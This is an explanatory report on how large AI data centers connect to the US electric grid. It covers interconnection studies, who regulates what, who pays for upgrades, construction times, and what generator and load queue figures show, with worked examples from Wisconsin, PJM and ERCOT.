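# Grid interconnection limits and the growth of frontier AI compute

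## How does electricity reach a data center?

Frontier compute is the computing capacity that companies use to train and run the most capable AI models. It sits in data centers, large buildings full of specialized chips, and the biggest now draw as much electricity as a large city. Before such a site can take power from the public grid, engineers have to study its effect on the network, the parties have to sign contracts, and someone usually has to build new equipment. This process, called interconnection, takes years in parts of the United States. *Large Load Reform*, a 2026 analysis by Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, attributes the delays to a surge of requests from customers far larger than those the process was developed for.

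### Power, energy and the size of a site

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is the total used over a period of time, measured in watt-hours. A 10-watt bulb that runs for five hours uses 50 watt-hours. A kilowatt is a thousand watts, a megawatt (MW) is a million and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion. A data center that draws 1 GW all year (8,760 hours) uses 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh).

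Data centers draw less than their full capacity on average, because chips sit idle and equipment needs maintenance. Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the size of AI data centers from satellite images and permits, puts their average draw at 60 to 80% of capacity, or 5.3 to 7 TWh a year for a 1 GW site. An average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*), which is a steady 1.2 kilowatts, so a constant gigawatt would supply a little over 800,000 homes.

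Interconnection depends much more on power than on energy, because a utility has to size its wires and transformers for the most a site may draw at any moment. Ostrovsky puts AI at only a few percent of American electricity use over a year, but all of a site's demand arrives in one place, which makes it harder to supply than that share suggests.

A data center's size may be given as IT power, which is what the computing equipment uses, or as facility power, which also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks sites by IT power. Unless it has better evidence, it assumes that peak facility power is 1.2 times as high for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 times as high for the rest, so a "1 GW data center" may need 1.4 GW from the grid. In Epoch AI's breakdown of a site full of recent Nvidia hardware,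 GPUs (the type of chip that does most AI work) get about 41% of the facility's power. Each watt for a GPU comes with another 0.53 watts for the rest of its server. Network switches and similar equipment multiply that total by 1.14, and cooling and losses multiply it by 1.4, which brings it to 2.44 watts.

The largest site in Epoch AI's data in late November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. Epoch AI estimates that it has 1,246 MW of IT power and computing capacity equivalent to nearly 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Overheads of 20 to 50%, the range for the sites Epoch AI tracks, would bring the facility's peak draw to between 1.5 and 1.9 GW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI makes these estimates from outside the site, and expects an IT power figure to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value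 only about 80% of the time. The record for a single site has doubled roughly every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Companies put so much equipment in one place because of how AI models are trained. A frontier model takes around 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, according to Ostrovsky, and finishing in a reasonable time takes hundreds of thousands of chips running at once. Each group of chips processes part of a batch of data and computes how the model's parameters should change. The groups must pool their results before the next batch can start. Slow links between them leave expensive chips idle, so companies have favored a single campus with very fast internal connections.

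A training run could also be split across several linked sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* models a 10 GW run spread over 23 sites connected by 4,800 km of optical fiber. Each batch would take about 5 seconds to process and about 220 milliseconds to synchronize, which would lengthen training by 5% at worst. The network would cost around $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centers. This network is hypothetical, though Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus wherever they can get enough power, because long links add points of failure and each extra location needs its own permits.

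### From the power plant to the server hall

The US regulator of interstate transmission and wholesale power sales is the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), a guide by its staff, follows the route from the generator onward. Generators produce electricity at 10,000 to 25,000 volts. A transformer near the plant raises this to between 100,000 and 765,000 volts for the long trip, because high voltage wastes less. The power a line delivers is proportional to voltage times current, while the power it loses as heat is

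loss = current² × resistance

Doubling the voltage halves the current needed to deliver the same power and cuts the loss in the wire to a quarter. Delivering that power at 20,000 volts instead of 345,000 would take about 17 times the current and lose about 300 times as much on the same wire.

Transmission lines meet at substations, which hold transformers and the circuit breakers that cut off damaged equipment. Near customers, other transformers lower the voltage to 120 and 240 volts for homes and to between 12,000 and 115,000 volts for some large factories and businesses. According to *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report on connecting large customers, where a data center joins the grid depends on its size, the cost and the network nearby. A 10 MW building can use local distribution lines. A gigawatt site would need about 48,000 amperes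 in each of the three wires of a 12,000-volt circuit, which is impractical, so it connects to the high-voltage network instead.

Inside the site, more transformers lower the voltage in steps until the power reaches the server racks. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over 2 meters tall, that holds 72 GPUs and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips, and large chillers release the heat outdoors. Diesel generators provide backup power during outages; plans for one of the sites that serve Anthropic include 238 of them. Some sites also use their own power plants. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* notes that xAI put gas turbines for its Colossus 2 site just across the state line in Mississippi,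 possibly to get faster approval.

Every piece of the route has a limit. Current heats a line and makes the metal stretch, and a line that sags into a tree causes a short circuit or similar failure, so each line has a thermal rating that limits how much current it can carry. According to Epoch AI, even the highest-capacity corridors in the US, which have two 765,000-volt circuits, carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. Operators also leave some capacity unused to meet the N-1 criterion, which requires the grid to survive the sudden loss of its most important line or generator without overloading anything else. Operators cannot send power down a chosen line, because it spreads over every available path. A new data center can therefore overload a line many miles away, so engineers model a whole stretch of the network before they let one connect.

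### Keeping supply and demand equal

The grid stores very little electricity. Batteries are spreading fast, but power plants still have to produce nearly all electricity at the instant customers use it. North American generators turn in step with one another and produce current that alternates at 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). When customers use more power than the plants produce, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning turbines, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When plants produce too much, the turbines speed up and the frequency rises.

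Frequency gives an operator a continuous measure of the balance between supply and demand across a network. FERC notes that if a large generator in Kentucky fails, frequency dips from Miami to Toronto. The weight of the spinning turbines slows the fall at first. Within a fraction of a second, devices called governors detect the drop in speed and admit more steam, and central controls then raise the output of selected plants. If frequency keeps falling, relays disconnect groups of customers to protect the rest of the system.

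Voltage reflects local conditions. It depends on reactive power, the part of the flow that sustains electric and magnetic fields in motors, transformers and lines without doing useful work. Reactive power does not travel far, so nearby generators or devices such as capacitor banks have to supply it. If there is too little, the voltage drops, which can damage motors and in the worst case spread into a collapse. Too much reactive power raises the voltage, which can break through insulation. An operator who sees normal frequency but low voltage at one substation can conclude that the network has enough generation at that moment and that the problem is near that substation.

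Very large data centers can disturb the grid. The 94 nuclear units in FERC's table of US power plants average a little over 1 GW each. If a 1 GW data center shuts off suddenly, it therefore changes the grid's frequency about as much as a reactor failure does, but raises it instead of lowering it.

The continent has four of these synchronized networks: the Eastern, the Western, Québec's, and the one that covers most of Texas. Only a few small direct-current links join them. Engineers call each network an "interconnection", which is also the word for the process of connecting a plant or a customer to the grid.

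### Who decides what

No single body approves a data center's connection in the United States. The developer deals first with the local utility, which owns the nearby wires, usually studies the request and in most cases sells the power. In much of the country, a separate grid operator balances supply and demand, runs wholesale markets and plans the regional network. PJM does this for the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, for instance, and ERCOT for most of Texas. Elsewhere, large utilities do these jobs themselves.

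FERC oversees interstate transmission and wholesale sales, meaning sales to companies that resell the power. States control retail rates, local distribution and the siting of power plants and lines, according to GAO, the audit agency of Congress. They regulate rates mostly through public utility commissions. Federal and state regulators therefore both have a say in who pays for a data center's new high-voltage line. In their account of the orders FERC sent to six grid operators in June 2026, Majkut and colleagues stress that FERC can demand clearer rules from the operators, but utilities and state commissions decide how to recover the costs from customers.

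Congress created a separate system for regulating grid reliability in 2005, two years after a blackout that began in Ohio spread through eastern Canada and New York. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit, writes and enforces mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. FERC can approve a standard or order NERC to develop one, but it cannot write one itself.

The organizations involved vary by location. Kahrl and Frick consider a 10 MW load on local lines in the territory of MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest. It would probably need a study from the distribution utility and another from a separate transmission owner, which would then have to coordinate with MISO. In California, a community-run supplier might have to find generating capacity for a new site. In Virginia, the utility would probably do this, and it could build a plant, sign a long-term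 contract or buy capacity in PJM's market.

Texas is the large exception, and it matters for AI because Epoch AI tracks more big AI sites there (15) than in any other state. The Federal Power Act of 1935 gave federal regulators authority over interstate electricity sales. Texas utilities avoided this oversight by not crossing state lines, according to The Texas Tribune's *Why does Texas have its own power grid* (2011). ERCOT's grid still lies wholly inside the state and is not synchronized with neighboring grids. According to FERC's *ERCOT* page, transmission within ERCOT is outside the commission's main powers over mergers, rates and terms of service. The Public Utility Commission of Texas and the state legislature oversee ERCOT instead.

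ERCOT has a few direct-current ties to other networks. According to a column in RTO Insider, a trade publication, its exemption survives because FERC ordered connections under sections 210 and 211 of the Federal Power Act, and not because the current is direct, as many people assume. The Act provides that obeying such an order does not bring a utility under FERC's wider authority. The exemption has limits, since some utilities in Texas lie outside ERCOT and trade in markets under FERC, and federal reliability rules cover the whole state, as the Baker Institute's *Connecting Past and Future* points out.

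### Two queues and two questions

Proposed power plants and batteries wait to connect to the grid in the generator queue, while proposed large consumers wait in the load queue. "Load" is the industry's word for anything that draws power. A large load is a customer big enough to need its own grid study, and the threshold ranges from about 10 to 75 MW depending on the region. FERC publishes standard procedures for large generators, but for loads Kahrl and Frick found a mix of formal and improvised processes that vary by utility. Articles about AI often mistakenly quote a generator's waiting time as a data center's.

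Planners must check whether the grid can carry the power each large load needs. Engineers add the new demand to a model of nearby lines and transformers, then check that equipment stays within its ratings and voltages stay within limits, even with a line or generator out of service. The result depends on the location. If the grid falls short, the remedy is equipment such as a transformer, a substation or a rebuilt line.

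Planners must also determine whether the region has enough generation to meet peak demand. Most grids have idle plants in most hours. Epoch AI gives the example of the Rock Springs gas plant in Maryland, which produces about 2% of what it could in a year because it runs only when local demand is highest. Any shortage occurs in those few hours, and a data center that runs day and night adds to demand in all of them. Fixing a shortage requires more generating capacity, but new plants must first get through the generator queue, so delays there can also delay data centers in the load queue. Kahrl and Frick note that in some places the wait for new plants may be the main thing holding up large loads. A site can be delayed by either a weak local line or a regional shortage of plants.

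By default, a utility provides firm service, which means it has to satisfy both conditions for every hour of the year. The utility works out how much generation, transmission and distribution capacity the customer's expected demand requires, builds whatever is missing, and charges the cost to the new customer or to all customers. Under non-firm service, the customer accepts that the grid may cut its supply when capacity is short, which the industry calls curtailment.

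Generators have long been able to choose between firm and non-firm access to the grid. Under FERC's procedures, a new plant can pay for the upgrades that firm access requires, or it can take access "as available", with lower costs and possibly an earlier start. It can also accept curtailment only until the necessary lines are ready. Loads have mostly lacked these options, though a few grid operators have begun to offer them. In principle, a data center could take firm service on the wires and non-firm service on generation, or the reverse. If a customer's non-firm service is permanent, planners may leave that customer out of the forecasts they use to decide what to build, and then no one builds the line or plant that would end its curtailments.

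## What happens between a request for power and a live connection?

Suppose a developer wants 500 MW for a data center in Wisconsin. Kahrl and Frick divide the usual process into six steps: an inquiry, a formal request, studies, an agreement, construction and the start of service. American Transmission Company (ATC), which owns the high-voltage network in parts of Wisconsin and three neighboring states, gives typical times for most of these steps in its *Load Interconnection Guide* (2025).

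### Inquiry and application

The developer starts with the local utility, because ATC does not sell power to end customers. At this stage the developer mainly wants to know which sites have spare capacity. ATC can run an indicative study, which is a quick, non-binding estimate of how much power the network could carry at a given place and date.

Developers often make the same inquiry in several states. Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues consider this rational in *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection* (2025), a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory report. A developer who applies in only one place could lose years if that connection is slow, and an extra application usually costs little.

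The utility makes the request formal by sending ATC a form with the site's location, the electrical characteristics of the load, a ten-year demand forecast and the work planned on the utility's own lines. ATC replies within 10 business days to confirm that the form is complete or ask for what is missing. Within 20 business days of receiving a complete form, it gives a first opinion on whether its network will need significant upgrades. Some utilities want more detail, such as Eversource, which asks how quickly the site's demand will rise and fall and how reliable its supply has to be.

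Texas requires evidence that a large project is serious. Under a 2025 state law known as SB6, a customer requesting 75 MW or more must show that it controls its site, disclose any similar request it is pursuing elsewhere in the state and pay at least $100,000 for studies. For a 500 MW site, the minimum fee is $200 per megawatt, which is unlikely to deter anyone.

By March 2026, Texas regulators had proposed a much larger sum, according to *Powering Texas at the Speed of Business* (Korgel, Mishra and Wu, 2026), a report on a symposium of regulators, utilities and developers. A customer might have to post financial security of $50,000 per megawatt before its study began, and only 20% would be refundable. The 500 MW developer would post $25 million and could get back $5 million. Symposium participants objected that developers would be risking this money before they knew when, or whether, the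 necessary lines would exist.

### The studies

The owner of the transmission lines usually does the studies. Some utilities start with a feasibility study, a rough check for obvious problems. Engineers then do a system impact study, in which they add the 500 MW to a computer model of the network and run three kinds of test.

- **Power flow.** Engineers check that equipment loads and voltages stay within limits, including when something is out of service.
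- **Short circuit.** A circuit breaker can interrupt only so much current. New lines and transformers, and any generators at the site, increase the current that would rush into a fault, so the utility may have to replace breakers nearby.
- **Stability.** Engineers simulate the seconds after a fault to see whether generators stay in step and the voltage recovers. For this they need a detailed model of how the site's electronics will react. Developers at the Texas symposium were unsure which model to supply. ATC does not count stability tests among its standard studies and may charge extra for them.

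Many upgrades result from the N-1 criterion, which engineers apply by removing one line or transformer at a time from a model of the grid. For example, a substation might have three identical lines that can each carry 600 MW, and existing customers that use up to 800 MW. At peak, each line carries about 267 MW. If one fails, the other two carry 400 MW each, well within their limit.

The data center raises the total to 1,300 MW. With all three lines working, each carries 433 MW, which is within its rating. If one fails, the other two have to carry 650 MW each, 8% above their rating, so the network fails the test. With a fourth line it would pass, because any single failure would leave three lines carrying 433 MW each.

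In this example, the substation could accept 400 MW without a new line, because two lines can carry 1,200 MW and existing customers use 800 MW. The last 100 MW of the request therefore accounts for the whole cost of the fourth line. On a real network, power divides unequally among lines and engineers have to test many more possible failures, but a small change in the size of a request can still greatly change its cost.

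Once engineers know which upgrades the site needs, they carry out a facilities study, which produces a design for the upgrades, a cost estimate and a schedule. The developer then decides whether to go ahead.

Published times for this work vary widely, partly because they cover different things. SPP, the grid operator for much of the central United States, aims to process most large loads within 90 days. SaskPower, the utility in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan, allows 120 days for an assessment that gives the customer options, estimated costs and a target date. ATC allows 6 to 18 months, but that includes comparing alternative designs and agreeing the scope of work with the local utility.

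### When another project withdraws

ATC generally studies requests in the order they become complete. Under such a system, engineers assume that the projects ahead in line will go forward and that the utility will build the upgrades those projects need.

Suppose a 450 MW data center and then a 100 MW factory apply at the same substation after the 500 MW site. When engineers study the data center, their model already includes the fourth line. The data center would bring total demand to 1,750 MW, and any three lines can carry 1,800 MW, so it needs no upgrade. The factory would bring the total to 1,850 MW, so it needs a fifth line.

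Now the 500 MW developer withdraws, and the utility drops its plan for the fourth line. The 450 MW site would bring demand to 1,250 MW, which is more than two lines can carry, so that site now needs the fourth line. The factory no longer needs a fifth, since four lines can easily serve the remaining 1,350 MW. Engineers have to redo both studies to find this out, and two customers whose plans haven't changed get very different bills.

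Restudies have long been a problem in the generator queue. In an extreme case described in Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), a restudy raised a 242 MW wind farm's upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million when the farm was already running. Participants in the Texas symposium complained that not only withdrawals but also more accurate data about a site could trigger a restudy, which gave developers a reason not to improve their data.

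Utilities can reduce restudies by analyzing several requests together, as a cluster or batch, and splitting the cost of common upgrades among them. If ten equal projects share a line and one leaves, each of the others pays a ninth of the cost instead of a tenth, as long as they still need the line. The benefit mostly disappears in a small cluster. If the two data centers in the example split the cost of the fourth line in proportion to their size, the 450 MW site's share would rise from 47% to 100% when the other site withdrew.

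Clusters also make it harder for a customer to choose when its study happens. Portland General Electric, in Oregon, limits clusters to loads above 5 MW in areas where planning is especially complex. Texas is moving to batches for all its large loads, starting with Batch Zero. Customers in a batch may get less capacity than they requested, and Korgel and colleagues warn that withdrawals could still force planners to divide the capacity again. PJM already groups power plants into cycles and still has to rerun, or "retool", its analysis. One wind farm's final study, from May 2026, is titled *AF2-177 Final System Impact Study (Retool 2) Report* (PJM, 2026).

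### Who pays

After the studies, the parties sign agreements that set the scope of the work, the schedule, the capacity the customer will receive and the customer's share of the cost. Utilities commonly charge the customer directly for equipment that serves only its site, such as a short connecting line. Charging the customer for upgrades to the shared network is more contentious, because other customers may benefit from them later.

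Kahrl and Frick give the example of a 500 MW data center joining a utility with 5,000 MW of peak demand. The utility's existing customers pay $5.00 a month per kilowatt of that peak for transmission, or $300 million a year. Upgrades for the data center add $20 million a year. Spread across all customers, including the data center, the new total of $320 million comes to $4.85 a month per kilowatt, so existing customers pay slightly less.

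The result depends on the cost of the upgrades. If they added $60 million a year in costs, the shared rate would rise to $5.45 and existing customers would pay 9% more. The data center's own upgrades would cost $10 a month for each kilowatt it uses. FERC lets transmission providers charge the higher of the average rate and the cost of the new customer's own upgrades, and some state commissions have told utilities to apply the same principle. The data center would then pay $10, covering its upgrades, and everyone else would still pay $5.00.

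East Kentucky Power Cooperative makes data centers pay the full cost of the new or upgraded lines and substations they need. Pacific Gas and Electric, in California, offers faster connections to customers who volunteer to pay upfront for transmission work. Many power plant owners pay upfront for the network upgrades their plants need and are repaid over about five years, and Kahrl and Frick suggest that utilities could offer large loads the same arrangement.

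Even a fair rate recovers the full cost of network upgrades only if the customer stays, because utilities collect it over decades. If a data center closes early, the remaining customers normally pay the rest. Maryland's consumer advocate made this argument in support of a 2025 bill that failed, and the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) acknowledges that New Mexico's customers face the same risk.

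Utilities therefore ask for collateral as well as study fees. AEP Ohio requires a data center to guarantee half of the minimum charges it will owe over its whole contract, unless it has a strong credit rating and cash worth more than ten times the guarantee. For example, a hypothetical 500 MW site with a 12-year contract, a charge of $10 per kilowatt per month and a minimum bill based on 85% of its capacity would owe at least $612 million over the contract, so its guarantee would be $306 million. Large technology companies can qualify for the exemption, but a smaller developer may need a bank or a well-funded tenant to provide the guarantee.

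### Construction

Construction usually takes longer than everything before it. ATC's estimates include design and the purchase of materials:

| What the connection needs | Construction time |
|---|---|
| Less than a mile of new transmission line | 18 to 30 months |
| More than a mile of new transmission line | 30 to 48 months |
| High-voltage transformers, gas-insulated substations, underground lines, other major reinforcements or certain state approvals | 48 to 60 months |

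A 500 MW site could easily fall into the slowest group. With ATC's 6 to 18 months of planning, the total would be four and a half to six and a half years.

Equipment accounts for part of the delay. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, and regulated utilities hesitate to order early because they usually cannot charge customers for a transformer until it is in service. In 2025 Colorado regulators let the utility Xcel Energy spend up to $200 million on transformers and circuit breakers before it had a definite use for them. When a project needs state approval, ATC will also start design and buy materials before the approval comes through if the customer or the local utility agrees to cover the cost.

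New lines on new routes take the longest. A utility can often put a replacement transformer on land it already owns, but a new line may cross many landowners' property, and the state may have to approve both the need for the line and its route. Powell and colleagues estimate that the transmission projects data centers need typically take five to ten years, compared with six to twelve months to design and build a data center.

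Experts disagree about whether paperwork or construction causes more delay. Kahrl and Frick say in one passage that construction is often the slowest step, and in another that studies often are. Participants in the Texas symposium thought that planning and approval could take longer than designing and building a line. Part of the disagreement comes from what people count as construction, since ATC includes the wait for state approval in its construction times. By ATC's figures, planning takes at most 18 months, while the fastest project in the last row of the table takes 48.

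Some customers would rather build the equipment themselves. FERC gives power plants this option for certain upgrades, and Pacific Gas and Electric offers it to large loads. Utilities worry about the quality of the work and may lose the profit they would earn by owning the equipment.

### Commissioning and staged energization

Before the connection goes live, crews check that the protective relays open the right breakers, that the meters are accurate and that the grid operator can see the site's demand. They then connect the transformers to the grid with no load attached, and the data center starts to draw power in stages.

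Under a staggered connection, the site can draw what the existing network can carry before all the upgrades are done, and the utility raises the limit as it finishes each one. In the N-1 example, the data center could take 400 MW immediately and the last 100 MW when the fourth line was ready. If its buildings were already complete, it would have to install controls or relays that kept its demand below the limit.

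Many sites grow in stages, as the developer finishes each data hall and fills it with servers. Utilities that limit how long a large customer can take to reach its full contracted demand most commonly allow five years. A 500 MW connection can therefore be live for years before the site draws 500 MW.

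## How long are the waits, and what do queue figures show?

Most published waiting times are for power plants. Grid operators and utilities post lists of plants waiting to connect, and researchers have compiled those lists for years. Figures for large loads are scarcer and harder to compare.

### How long power plants wait

*Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025), published by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, is a national record of generators' requests to connect to the grid, and this edition runs to the end of 2024. It combines more than 80 files from 56 grid operators and utilities, which together cover about 97% of US generating capacity. Of the roughly 36,000 requests, about 4,400 led to working plants, developers withdrew 20,900, and nearly all the rest were still active. The dataset excludes data centers and all other loads, as well as plants that connect to local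 distribution lines or sit behind a customer's meter.

An edition with data to the end of 2025 followed in July 2026. According to the American Public Power Association, it lists 2,061 GW of generation and storage waiting to connect, down from a peak of nearly 2,600 GW at the end of 2023. The country's power plants had a total capacity of about 1,320 GW at the end of 2024.

The lab measures a wait from the date a project entered the queue to the date it began commercial operation. The median wait was 22 months for plants that opened in 2008, 36 months for those that opened in 2015, 55 months for 2024 and, according to the newest edition, more than five years for 2025. Advanced Energy United, a trade association, gives 20 months for 2005 and 60 months for 2025 in its press release *Transmission grid connection processes improving, but still too slow and unpredictable* (2026).

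FERC's procedures for large generators apply above 20 MW, and the median time to a signed interconnection agreement is twice as long for projects above that threshold as for those below it.

| Size of plant | Median time from request to signed agreement | Median time from request to operation |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 MW | 12 months | 18 months |
| 5 to 20 MW | 18 months | 32 months |
| 100 to 200 MW | about 30 months | 49 months |
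| Over 200 MW | about 30 months | 56 months |

Much of the five-year median wait comes after the grid operator has finished its studies. The median time from signed interconnection agreement to operation rose from 11 months for plants that opened in 2007 to 35 months for those that opened in 2024. After signing, the developer may still be looking for permits, financing or a buyer for the power. Solar plants that have opened in California since 2018 typically took more than four years after signing, which Rand and colleagues attribute largely to causes outside the interconnection process.

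The national median also depends on which regions supply the data. Texas accounts for 55% of the plants in the 2024 figure. ERCOT lets a plant connect without waiting for upgrades to the wider network, then cuts its output when lines are full. Since 2010, its plants have taken about 23 months on average to reach an agreement, against about 35 months elsewhere. MISO had the largest queue of any grid operator at the end of 2024, but the median includes none of its plants, so the 55-month figure is a poor guide for a developer in the Midwest.

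*2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends*, a report from the energy data vendor Enverus, gives an average wait of 2.9 years for ERCOT projects that reached construction in 2025. Plants reach construction well before they open, so this figure isn't comparable with Berkeley Lab's, which measures the wait until opening.

### Most proposed plants never open

Of the capacity in grid connection requests made between 2000 and 2020, 13% was running by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75%. The figures stop at 2020 because it is too early to know the outcome of newer requests. The share running is higher when counted by project, at 19% for requests from 2000 to 2019.

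Completion rates vary by region and technology. In ERCOT, 22% of the capacity that applied to connect between 2000 and 2019 was completed, compared with 8% in New York. The rate was 17% for gas, 9% for solar and 5% for batteries. PJM (2025) reported to FERC a historical completion rate of about 5% for renewable projects in its region. Even a signed interconnection agreement is weak evidence that a plant will be built, because more than 40% of projects that reach one still withdraw.

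These rates matter for reading the waiting times, which cover only plants that opened. For example, if ten plants apply in 2018, three might open after four, five and six years, while six withdraw and one is still waiting in 2026. The median wait is five years, and it would stay at five if the last plant never opened, but only 30% of the plants had opened by 2026. The median also reflects past conditions, since a plant that opened in 2025 after five years went through its early studies under the 2020 rules.

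Developers withdrew more than 750 GW from interconnection queues in 2025, the most on record. FERC's Order 2023 was probably one cause. It moved regions to cluster studies and required larger deposits and firmer control of land. Withdrawals peaked in the second half of the year, according to *Check out the Latest LBNL Queued Up Data* by Interconnection.fyi, the company that collects the lab's data. The company links the peak to a new federal tax law and to large clusters in MISO and SPP, where developers had to commit or withdraw.

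Some withdrawals are administrative. PJM told developers with requests from 2022 and 2023 to reapply under its new process, then removed 353 old entries, totaling 43 GW, in May 2026 (Interconnection.fyi, *Queues Are Healing*, 2026). Its whole active queue fell from 424 GW in 2023 to 31 GW in June 2026 (Wilson, *US interconnection queue reforms make impact as withdrawn capacity tops 1.8 TW*, 2026). That drop overstates the loss of developer interest, because 715 new projects, totaling more than 200 GW, had qualified for the first cycle of PJM's new process.

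Totals also differ by source. Interconnection.fyi counted 1,919 GW in the national queue at the end of June 2026. S&P Global (2026) counted 1,740 GW for the same month, about 9% less.

The queue's growing share of gas matters more to data centers than its shrinking total. Active gas capacity rose from 247 to 305 GW in the first half of 2026, while solar fell to 682 GW. By capacity, proposed gas plants have been about twice as likely as solar plants to get built, and they can run at night. The smaller queue could therefore deliver more power when the grid is short.

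### Is the generator queue getting faster?

Interconnection.fyi reports that plants opening in the first half of 2026 had waited a median of 4.8 years, down from 5.5 years for those that opened in 2025. Projects that withdrew had spent a median of 21 months in the queue, down from 35 months in 2025 and 40 in 2024. The company attributes this to studies now exposing weak projects sooner, as Order 2023 intended.

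That may be right, but both medians could easily have changed for other reasons. Six months of openings is a small sample, and a few more Texas plants would lower the median. The median time to withdrawal would also have fallen after any big clear-out of the oldest projects, because those left to withdraw would be younger. Signed agreements are better evidence of progress. In 2025 ERCOT, SPP, MISO and CAISO, the operator for most of California, each signed agreements for a record amount of capacity.

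In PJM, faster studies can do little to shorten waits where transmission lines still have to be built. PJM (2026) says its new process should take one to two years. But *Unlocking the Grid*, a report by the environmental group NRDC, finds that 94% of the plants that finished PJM's latest study cycle face network upgrades that will take three years or more. Almost none of that capacity can connect before 2029.

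### Where "eight years in PJM" comes from

*Project Stalled*, an article in the trade publication Data Center Frontier, puts the wait for large loads such as data centers in PJM at more than eight years in some cases, but cites no source for the figure.

The eight-year figure probably comes from a statistic about power plants. *PJM's Speed to Power Problem and How to Fix It*, from the clean energy nonprofit RMI, reports that the average time from application to commercial operation in PJM rose from less than two years in 2008 to over eight in 2025. RMI originally wrote that PJM took eight years to process a request. In November 2025 it corrected this to eight years to bring a new plant online, which includes whatever the developer does after signing the interconnection agreement. Quartz repeats the figure correctly and credits RMI, but in an article about data center demand, where a reader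 could easily mistake it for the data center's own wait.

The average wait is a poor guide even for a new power plant. PJM stopped reviewing new requests in 2022 and resumed only in 2026, so almost all the plants that opened in 2025 had applied before the pause. Without newer projects in the queue, the average wait of those that finish rises each year even if the work proceeds at the same pace. The average may well rise further, because the projects in PJM's latest study cycle entered the queue between 2018 and 2020, and any that open in 2029 will have taken nine to eleven years.

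### What is known about large loads

For large loads, the evidence on waits consists mostly of statements by individual utilities, grid operators and analysts, each about a particular region or type of project. Kahrl and Frick found that utilities run the connection process differently, so one may count the wait from the first inquiry and another from a complete application.

The longest reasonably sourced wait is about seven years. Majkut and colleagues write that developers in some regions wait "as long as seven years" for a connection, which is a maximum and not a typical wait. The upper end of ATC's range for a 500 MW site in Wisconsin is six and a half years. SPP's 90-day target is much shorter, but it covers only the studies.

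The reported length of a wait also depends on which date counts as its end. A site might get 400 of its 500 MW in the second year and the last 100 MW in the fifth, so a utility could truthfully report a wait of either two years or five. A data center that grows hall by hall may have no single date that matters, unlike a power plant, which has one date on which it starts commercial operation.

Some published queue figures don't include waiting times. Data Center Frontier reports that New York's grid operator has 48 requests from large loads, totaling about 12 GW, and describes them as projects stuck in line. The count doesn't show how long any of them has waited, or whether the developer would be ready to build if a connection were available now.

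### Why a load queue measures interest

ERCOT's load queue was 63 GW at the end of 2024, according to Clean Power Press (2026), a news digest. By late 2025 it had reached about 226 GW. *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (Walton, 2026) reports that it was 438 GW in June 2026, almost 90% of it data centers. The queue therefore grew sevenfold in about 18 months. Published totals become outdated quickly at this rate. Clean Power Press still gave 226 GW as the current total five days before Walton's article appeared.

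ERCOT's generator queue held 421 GW in the same month, coincidentally close to the data center total. This doesn't mean Texas has enough generation planned for those data centers. Neither queue is a construction plan, and the generator total is mostly solar and batteries, which can't supply their full rated output around the clock.

The 438 GW of new demand in ERCOT's load queue is more than four times the highest demand the grid has ever met, and Texas could not plausibly serve it within a few years. ERCOT added about 23 GW of generation in 2024 and 2025 combined, and at that pace matching the queue would take 38 years. ERCOT officials have disavowed the demand forecasts resulting from the influx of data centers, according to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (2026).

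Some of the requests are duplicates. If a company plans one 500 MW data center and applies in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Virginia and Arizona, the five queues together grow by 2,500 MW, and four of the utilities will lose the customer however fast they work. Texas requires large customers to disclose similar requests within the state, which helps ERCOT find duplicates there, but the rule doesn't cover the applications in the other four states.

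Other requests are speculative. A landowner with no tenant can apply in the hope of selling the site to a company that needs power, and a $100,000 study fee is small compared with what the site might be worth with a connection. Even a serious developer has reason to request enough power for a full campus that it may only partly build, because a later request for more could go to the back of the queue.

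Queue figures can also understate demand, because a site that relies entirely on its own generators may never enter a load queue. These omissions are probably small compared with the duplicate and speculative requests in Texas, but they mean that the queue isn't strictly an upper limit on demand.

On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered a pause on new data center connections in ERCOT until the grid operator had audited the projects. The audit covers 250 to 300 projects in Batch Zero, the first group that ERCOT will study together (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*). These projects total 200 GW, more than twice ERCOT's record peak demand. They average 670 to 800 MW each, so a typical one would draw nearly as much power as San Diego. More than 1,800 projects had applied in all, and Batch Zero is the part of the queue closest to approval.

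ERCOT is checking whether the projects are ready to build (Weber, 2026, *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking*) and aimed to finish by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). The research firm BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW of data center load (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). That is a quarter of Batch Zero and about 11% of the June queue.

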